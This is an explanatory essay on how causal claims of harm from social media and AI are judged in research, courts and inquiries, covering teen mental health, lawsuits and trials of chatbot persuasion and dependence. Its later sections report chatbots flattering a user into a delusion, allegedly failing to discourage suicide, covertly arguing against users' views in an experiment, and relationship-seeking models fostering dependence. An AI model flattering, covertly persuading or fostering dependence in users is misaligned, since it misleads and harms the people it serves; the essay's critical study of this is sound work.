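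None of these statistics shows that social media caused the problems, and adjusting for more factors doesn't always help. Orben and Przybylski adjusted for how close teenagers were to their parents. If a distant family leads a girl to use her phone more and also makes her depressed, leaving out closeness would make the phone look more harmful than it is. But if heavy use causes the distance, adjusting for closeness removes part of the harm they were trying to measure. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first, so neither −0.068 nor −0.005 is a reliable estimate of the effect.

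The gap between teenagers' and parents' reports is similarly ambiguous. A gloomy teenager might overstate both her phone use and her unhappiness, which would create a false association. But parents often don't know how unhappy their children are.

### Haidt and Rausch's seven lines of evidence

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that surveys are only one part of a much larger case. In the World Happiness Report and in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, they present seven lines of evidence:

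1. what young people say about social media
2. what parents, teachers and clinicians say
3. internal company documents
4. surveys taken at one time
5. studies that follow the same people over time
6. experiments in which people cut down
7. natural experiments.

They also argue that many null findings come from "blending" social media with email, depression with general well-being, or teenage girls with adults. The reanalysis of Orben and Przybylski's surveys supports this, as does a 2019 study they cite of nearly 11,000 14-year-olds from the same British survey. In that study, girls who spent at least five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to meet the criteria for depression as girls who spent less than one hour.

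However, the seven lines of evidence are not independent. Nearly half of the young people in a Harris Poll survey wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, and 44% of American parents in a Pew survey named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Both groups have heard for years that social media causes depression, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

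Testimony is much better evidence of direct harms. A boy whom a stranger blackmails with a nude photo knows what happened and on which app. A Snap employee wrote that the company received about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month. But Haidt and Rausch sometimes overstate how common direct harms are. Meta found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and Haidt and Rausch use this to estimate that 5.7 million American adolescents receive them each week. At that rate, 5.7 million would require about 44 million users, but the country has only about 13 million people aged 13 to 15. The figure for that age group would be at most 1.7 million, which is still alarming.

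Studies that follow people over time are central to the dispute because they can show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* recounts the psychologist Candice Odgers's argument in *Nature* that young people with existing mental health problems go on to use social media more, rather than the reverse. Haidt and Rausch reply with a large American study in which rising social media use preceded rising depression, while earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. This is good evidence against Odgers's explanation in that sample, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, bullying at age 12 could lead a girl to spend more time online at 13 and to become depressed at 14.

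Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*. They report that associations tend to shrink when researchers adjust for teenagers' earlier mental health, and that self-reported screen time is inaccurate and doesn't distinguish chatting with a friend from watching videos about dieting. They also cite a finding that the link between technology use and well-being did not strengthen between 2005 and 2017. It should have strengthened if newer platforms were much more harmful per hour. These are strong reasons to doubt precise estimates of the harm, but random errors in measuring screen time would usually make a real association look smaller.

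The natural experiments add the most to the surveys because the two are likely to err in different ways. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived. Some of it used hospital diagnoses, which don't depend on how teenagers answer a questionnaire. But fast internet also brought games, streaming and pornography, so this research is better evidence of harm from something online than of harm from Instagram in particular.

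### What the expert panels agreed on

In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that published research had not shown that social media was changing adolescents' health at the population level. The committee still proposed steps to protect young people in the meantime, according to *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023).

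That finding describes a lack of evidence and does not mean social media is harmless. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticize the committee for saying that studies following people over time could not establish causation, which implies that only experiments could. Experiments on individuals can't measure a change in a whole population, so the committee was partly asking for the wrong kind of evidence.

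Official reports also differ because their writers read different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on teenagers and social media. All three drew on similar types of research, yet less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

For *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts* (2025), Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked a much larger group, more than 120 researchers, to judge 26 claims drawn from Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer surveys separately, organizers summarize the answers, and the experts criticize the summaries over several rounds. The final percentages exclude people who answered "I don't know".

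| Final statement | Experts rating it accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the United States over two decades | 99.2% |
| Heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause some sleep problems | 97.6% |
| The evidence can't confirm that heavy use harms attention | 97.4% |
| Social media may be associated with perfectionism among girls | 96.9% |
| The evidence can't show whether a minimum age of 16 would help or not | 93.7% |

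These numbers measure agreement about the state of the evidence, not agreement that social media is harmful. The organizers revised the statements between rounds to address objections, and almost anyone can accept that one thing "may be associated with" another. The statement about sleep is more informative because it is explicitly causal.

The panel may also have leaned toward Haidt's side. He and Rausch helped draft the claims, and some evidence suggests that critical experts were more likely to drop out. The organizers invited Odgers, Orben, Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, but none of them is an author of the paper. Even so, two-thirds of the experts said at the start that the overall effect on teenagers depends on context, while 26% called it negative and 4% positive.

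### Three disagreements in one argument

Some of the dispute is about facts that better data can settle, such as whether heavy use usually comes before depression or after it. The British trial that limits social media for whole year groups at school should help, as would using phone records instead of teenagers' own estimates of their screen time.

Other disagreements are about the estimand, the quantity being estimated, and more data won't resolve them. Orben and Przybylski's headline result concerned all technology and all teenagers, while Haidt and Rausch are mainly concerned with girls who spend five or more hours a day on social media. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. Haidt and Rausch's own questions about product safety and national trends also have different estimands.

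The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence is needed before acting. Before their discussions, more than 56% of Capraro's experts believed that each of three restrictions would help: no smartphones before high school, no social media accounts before 16 and no phones in schools. By the end, more than 93% agreed that the evidence for each was too preliminary. These views are consistent, but someone who holds both has to decide whether to act on a belief that the evidence doesn't yet establish.

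Suppose that a ban has a probability *p* of working, that it would bring a benefit *B* if it worked, and that it would do harm *C* if it didn't. It is worth adopting if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If *B* and *C* are equal, any chance of success above 50% is enough. That resembles the "preponderance of evidence" that Haidt and Rausch consider sufficient, according to NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*. If a failed ban would do twice as much harm as a successful one would do good, the threshold rises to 67%. Two people who agree about every study and put the chance of success at 60% would therefore disagree about the ban if one used the 50% threshold and the other used 67%.

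Sceptics tend to think restrictions have serious downsides. Some of Capraro's experts warned that blanket restrictions could cut LGBTQ+ teenagers off from support, and Mansfield and colleagues worry about the privacy risks of checking everyone's age. They also point out that South Korea blocked under-16s from online games after midnight for ten years, apparently with no effect. Haidt and Rausch think waiting would do more harm, because each year more children go through puberty on the platforms. A small trial of a restriction has much smaller downsides than a national law, so it needs less proof.

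### A checklist for a new claim of harm

1. Which product, feature and version does the claim blame, and whom did it supposedly harm?
2. Would other reasonable choices of exposure, outcome or group change the answer?
3. How many extra cases would there be per 1,000 people? A doubled risk and 0.4% of the variation can describe the same data.
4. Could the problem have come before the exposure, or could something else have caused both?
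5. Did the researchers adjust for anything that the product itself may have changed?
6. Does the same method also find "harm" from something that should be harmless?
7. Which way is each method likely to err, and do any of the studies that agree have different weaknesses?
8. Do the critics dispute the facts, have a different question in mind or want more proof?
9. What would it cost to act if the claim is false, and to wait if it is true?

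## Attributing harm in a single case: courts, coroners and inquiries

A government considering a ban can reason about averages, but a court or a coroner has to decide whether a platform harmed a particular person. Neither can wait for researchers to agree. Dreyer (1994) points out in *An epidemiologic view of causation* that courts must reach decisions even when nobody knows the true causes.

Lawyers separate general causation, whether an exposure can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in one person. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, but a builder with lung cancer may have got it from smoking. Epidemiology addresses general causation, according to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges. The trials, launch studies and surveys of social media also address general causation.

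### From a group's risk to one person's odds

Epidemiologists have a formula for moving from general to specific causation. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers who don't use an app become depressed, compared with 150 of every 1,000 who do. The relative risk is 150/100, or 1.5. If the app caused the whole difference, 50 of the 150 depressed users owe their depression to it. When nothing distinguishes those 50 from the rest, the chance that the app caused any one user's depression is 50/150, or 33%. In general:

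probability of causation = 1 − 1 / relative risk

A relative risk of 2 corresponds to a 50% probability that the exposure caused a given case. Because a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that her claim is more likely than not, some American courts look for a relative risk above 2, known as the doubling test. Regulators can act on much less, as Judge Jack Weinstein wrote in a passage quoted in a legal blog post, *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (Tortini, 2014). *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) reports that judges on the UK Supreme Court have taken differing views of the test.

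The formula gives very different results for different studies of social media. Facebook's arrival at American colleges raised depression from about 25 to 27 in every hundred students, which gives a relative risk of 1.08 and a probability of causation of 7%. Among a million students, that would mean 20,000 extra cases, but none of the 270,000 depressed students could use the 7% figure to show that Facebook probably caused their depression.

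In the British survey, by contrast, girls who spent at least five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as light users, which gives a probability of 62% if social media caused the whole difference. If half of the extra risk came from something else, such as bullying, the relative risk due to social media would be about 1.8 and the probability 45%, which is below the legal threshold.

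Even an accurate relative risk often gives only a lower bound. The formula counts only extra cases, so it leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner. In the first example, if the app made 50 of the other 100 depressed users become depressed at 14 instead of 18, it harmed 100 of the 150, or 67%. The formula also understates harm when the app protects some users. If the app prevented 30 cases and caused 80, there would still be 150 cases (100 − 30 + 80), but it would have caused 53% of them.

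Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes the point about earlier illness, because researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after exposure. These calculations help if the data exist, but they don't identify whose illness came early.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Coroners and juries rarely rely on the formula alone, because they can learn things about a person that an average leaves out. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after harming herself. The inquest, held in September 2022, had detailed records of what she had seen online. Of the 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had sent her emails suggesting more images about depression.

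The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that this content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her requesting it.

These records are far better evidence of exposure than a teenager's estimate of her screen time, but they can't show what would have happened without the posts. Depression may have led her to look for such material, after which the recommenders supplied more. That wouldn't clear the platforms, since the extra material could have made her illness worse, but nobody could test whether she would otherwise have lived. Walker judged that a large amount of extreme material had affected a vulnerable girl. His judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many other deaths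 such material causes. English law also bars coroners from deciding civil or criminal liability, so he did not have to consider whether the companies should pay.

### Which experts the Los Angeles jury could hear

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the claims of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. It was the first case of its kind to reach a jury, and a test case for about 2,000 others.

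Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl decided which of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation could testify. California judges exclude expert opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis, and leave the jury to choose between competing opinions, so her ruling, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), did not decide whether the experts were right. An expert may also base a causal conclusion on studies that did not reach one.

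Kuhl admitted ten of the eleven experts, including Jean Twenge, and excluded a Danish psychologist who had not explained her method (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). Twenge argued that the evidence met all nine of Bradford Hill's viewpoints, although she had first learned of them from a blog post by another of the plaintiffs' experts. The companies objected that the National Academies had found no proof of harm at the population level. Kuhl replied that they could raise this in cross-examination.

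The companies' best objection concerned Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs had to blame design features such as notifications and endless scrolling rather than the posts themselves. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, could not name a study that had varied the features while keeping the content the same. Kuhl answered that many studies had found harm regardless of what content people viewed, which suggested that the features were responsible.

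That inference is weak because a study that ignores content does not hold it constant. If most teenagers see upsetting posts, such a study could find harm even if the features caused none. The missing experiment would change the features while keeping the posts the same, the reverse of the browser studies on X. Kuhl only had to decide whether the jury could hear the argument, and her answer was enough for that.

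Judges can exclude opinions from defense experts too. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that a judge in the parallel federal litigation barred key opinions from the companies' experts in March 2026.

### What the jury decided

Kaley testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and that she used to hide in the school bathroom to check her likes. She said she became depressed and developed a distorted view of her body. Meta and Google pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home. They also said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

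The jury did not have to find that the platforms were the main cause. Under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard instruction, a cause is a "substantial factor" if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. It can be one of several causes, as long as its contribution was not "remote or trivial". *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) adds that a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility because something else was also a substantial factor. Meta could therefore still be responsible even if abuse at home did more damage than Instagram.

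The test still includes a counterfactual, since conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Here the conduct was negligent design, so the relevant comparison is between the Instagram that Kaley used and a reasonably designed one. The deactivation trials don't help much because they compare using an app with leaving it. The jurors had to imagine Kaley's life with a safer Instagram. A scientist without data on that comparison could report that the answer is unknown, but a jury has to find for one side.

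On March 25 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Asks Court to Toss Verdict in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Kuhl refused a new trial on June 9 and again rejected the Section 230 defense, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would also appeal. Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

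### The settlements

In August 2026 Meta settled with most of the states during another trial, in which California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) initially reported a $17 billion settlement with 47 states. A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Only New Mexico and Florida did not join, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*.

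Meta may pay much less than the headline figure of its 47-state settlement. About $12 billion is guaranteed, spread over ten years. Meta owes the other $5.3 billion or so only if Google and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay about the same amount, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18. They include:

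- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no like counts or cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed without personalization.

If rivals agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Only the optional feed on this list directly changes the recommender, and endless scrolling remains. An independent auditor will check compliance, but its reports will probably stay confidential, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

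Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement is weak evidence for or against causation. If a company would otherwise pay either the full $200 billion or nothing, settling for $12 billion makes financial sense if it puts its chance of losing above 6%.

Settlements have also kept other juries from reaching verdicts. Meta settled with two more teenagers in October, one just before a second Los Angeles trial and the other after jury selection had begun, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. The two teenagers whose cases were chosen to follow Kaley's had already settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). One verdict among thousands of lawsuits can't show how many of the other plaintiffs have good claims.

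### Do the verdicts outrun the science?

Critics think the courts have treated a disputed theory as fact. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that social media doesn't appear to be inherently harmful to children, and that broad restrictions would hurt the many who benefit from it. It quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people whose use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority.

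Nesi's view is compatible with the verdict, since Kaley claimed to belong to that small group. It is a better argument against treating the verdict as proof that Instagram harms teenagers in general, which the jury did not decide. The critics have a stronger case when they question the link between particular features and harm, because there is little experimental evidence on it.

The main reply to the critics is that courts judge conduct as well as causation. The jury answered seven questions about Meta on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), and only two were about the cause of Kaley's harm. The others covered whether Meta had been negligent, whether it knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognize, and whether it had failed to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given. A company can have a duty to warn about a risk before scientists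 have measured it. Internal research such as Project Mercury may therefore be better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it did. The states also relied heavily on Meta's own research, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

However, the reply doesn't remove the need to prove causation in Kaley's case. The jury also had to find that the missing warning was a substantial factor in her harm, meaning that a warning would have made a difference. It is hard to know whether an 11-year-old already using an app meant for people over 13, or her parents, would have heeded one.

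Claims of deception often avoid the problem. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about its platforms' safety. In October a judge there imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta says it will appeal. The penalty is more than four thousand times Kaley's award, so the size of a penalty does not indicate how much psychological harm a court has found.

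### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

Inquiries into mass violence also have to explain a single case, but on the scale of a country. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and collected hateful posts by officials, monks and others. In its 2018 report, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective.

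These findings concern how people used Facebook and how the company behaved. The mission was more careful about causation in its report, and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real-world violence. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

Later reports added evidence about both the platform and the people using it. In November 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) drew on the documents that Frances Haugen leaked, and argued that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred and that Meta had substantially contributed to the atrocities. In 2024 another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reported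 that the military had secretly run a network of Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya.

Together, the documents and testimony are strong evidence that Facebook carried an organized hate campaign and failed to act on warnings. They don't establish that the killings would not have happened without Facebook. The army had its own chain of command and launched its military operation after militants attacked police posts. Mobs had also attacked Rohingya in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online. It is plausible that Facebook's ranking made the violence worse, but nobody has compared what people in Myanmar saw with what they would have seen in an unranked feed.

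One earlier episode comes closer to a test. In July 2014, riots broke out in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook. The government blocked Facebook there, and the violence subsided. This resembles the German evidence from Facebook outages, but it is a single case, and the authorities had also imposed a curfew.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, four over suicides and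 three over delusions.

States have since sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". As with Meta, a claim that OpenAI misled the public may not require proof that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

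Chat logs are much better evidence of exposure than anything in the social media cases. They record every word in order, including any beliefs the user expressed at the start and how the chatbot responded. The company's own model also generated the replies, so it is harder to blame a third party for the content.

The logs don't establish general causation. Suppose 100 million Americans used a harmless chatbot and their suicide rate was about the national one, 14 per 100,000 a year. About 14,000 users would die by suicide each year, and some would have told the chatbot how they felt. A long list of such conversations could therefore be compatible with a chatbot that has no effect on suicide, or with one that saves more people than it harms. Researchers would need to compare suicide rates among users and similar non-users, and even that comparison could be biased, because distressed people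 may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

Delusions can be easier to trace because their content may appear first in the chatbot's replies. Allan Brooks, a Canadian and one of the seven plaintiffs, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 and became convinced that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him, the *New York Times* reported. He began to give up the belief when he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

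A different chatbot might not have prevented the delusion, despite Gemini's skeptical answer. When the *Times* gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude the earlier conversation and let them continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Gemini may have answered skeptically before because it was given the idea without the earlier conversation.

Courts could replay a log this way to compare a chatbot with a safer version, much as the YouTube study used bots to replay people's viewing histories. The comparison would help establish whether a reasonable company could have prevented a dangerous reply. But the later messages in a log are partly reactions to the original chatbot, and with different replies the person might have written something else, called a friend or opened another app. Trials of chatbots can estimate such effects on average, but not what Adam Raine would have done.

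## What studies of today's AI systems have established by these standards

Critics blame AI systems for many harms, but only a few of these claims have been studied enough to judge. Three of them are that chatbots change people's political views, that chatbots make people lonely or dependent, and that AI takes jobs from young workers. Researchers have run randomized trials on the first two, but the evidence on jobs comes mostly from employment records.

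### What a chatbot can do in fourteen minutes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a model or a person, without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

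Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The debaters had chosen the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and accurate claims seemed to work no better than inaccurate ones. That second finding is a correlation across 13 groups, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment on length and speed.

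When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after one month.

These trials estimate the effect of a conversation on someone who has agreed to have it. They share a weakness with Haroon and colleagues' scripted YouTube accounts, which clicked on everything the site recommended. Paid participants read what the chatbot writes, but voters can ignore it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that had chatbots text voters, of whom only 1.7% replied. If the chatbot moved those voters as much as the models moved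 Hackenburg's participants, the average effect on everyone the campaign texted would be:

share who reply × effect on those who reply = 0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the difficulty of reaching people. The paper put the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. That saving is useful for a campaign, but it is a much smaller advantage than the contest with the debaters would suggest.

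### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people use every day already has their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second got an ordinary chatbot, and the third got an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

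Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. If the groups were equal in size and people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 SD. The covert effect could then be zero or as large as 0.08 SD, which is still far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

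This experiment has the main strengths of Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week study of X: random assignment, weeks of ordinary use and no need for a platform's permission. It is much better evidence of what a slanted chatbot would do to its users than a survey experiment would be. However, the estimate reflects both how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so the effect could be larger for a subject that users ask about every day, or for voting in the week before an election.

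### From one session to a whole society

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument is convincing for campaigns that have to find an audience. But a small average effect can still matter for a society for at least two reasons.

The effect on a population depends partly on the direction of persuasion. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so many of the shifts would cancel out across a population. They would not cancel out if a company slanted its chatbot the same way for everyone. If that chatbot made every voter 1 percentage point more likely to back one candidate, an evenly divided electorate would split 51 to 49, which is enough to decide a close election.

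The other is timing, because a temporary effect can matter if people act before it fades. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later, but the charity kept the original donations, just as a vote still counts if the voter changes her mind a week later.

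It is less clear whether ordinary chatbots push people in one direction without being told to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect when the researchers did not tell the models to argue for a side. The confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter, so the null result is informative. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations changed opinions even without instructions to persuade. The studies differed in format and subject, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it makes the null result harder to generalize.

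Election results add little evidence. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. This makes a huge effect from such advertising unlikely, but many other things also influenced voters, and advertisements may not affect people the way conversations with AI do.

### Loneliness and dependence: what the researchers randomized

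*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

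The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but the researchers say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The most worrying result was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but someone who loses a friend halfway through may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The surveys of teenagers' screen time that Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed have the same weakness.

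In the randomized comparisons, people who used either voice were less lonely than people who used text, but only by about 0.05 SD or less. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assignment had changed. People with the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer chats make people lonelier, the adjustment would hide some of the harm from a voice that keeps people talking.

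Randomly varying the suspected cause is a better method. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this by adjusting a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first but tired of them. These versions still increased distress at separation and the wish for future companionship. Because the researchers controlled the strength of the behavior, this is stronger evidence that a design can create dependence than the MIT and OpenAI trial provides. The same research also found that a month of daily emotional conversations did not improve people's emotional health.

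### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, supplied the missing comparison with people who don't use AI. They borrowed the design of the Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials and paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the two-week group, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 implied by the published P value. The group also reported more in-person contact. Neither their emotional state nor the time they spent working changed significantly. The software blocked more than thirty AI assistants, so people could not easily switch to another, which is one improvement on the Instagram trial.

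The result is interesting because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Giving it up may have led them to ask friends and colleagues for help, though only about 8% of the two-week group's written answers explicitly mentioned this. The loneliness result is also statistically fragile. Its P value is 0.028, and a simple correction for even two main outcomes would require one below 0.025. Loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower two weeks after the experiment, but almost a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up survey.

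Like the Facebook trials, this one estimates the effect of individuals quitting on their own. If whole offices or groups of friends gave up AI together and turned to each other for help, the effect could be larger.

### Companions and flattery

The measured effect of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, depends on what they are compared with. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, talking to a companion temporarily relieves loneliness, more than watching YouTube does and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. A companion could therefore benefit someone who would otherwise have watched videos and harm someone who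 would otherwise have called a friend.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people saw less of others. But only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers also did not control who kept using the service, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have relied on it more.

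Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people each used one of two chatbots, one instructed to call their actions reasonable and the other to call them unreasonable. With no neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't show how much flattery alone changes people, because any difference between the groups could come from flattery, unfair criticism or both.

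*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Flattering chatbots consistently made people feel good at the time, but did not make them more intellectually humble or closer to the people in their lives. A company that judged its chatbot by users' ratings after each conversation would miss this, much as a company that judged its feed algorithm by engagement would miss effects that engagement doesn't measure.

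### Who the trials leave out

The lawsuits against AI companies mostly concern people in crisis, including teenagers, and trials of ordinary adults provide little evidence about such people. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40. Participants prone to strong emotional attachment tended to end the trial lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. These findings were exploratory and the traits were not randomly assigned, so the results help identify whom to study next but don't show that the chatbot harmed these people.

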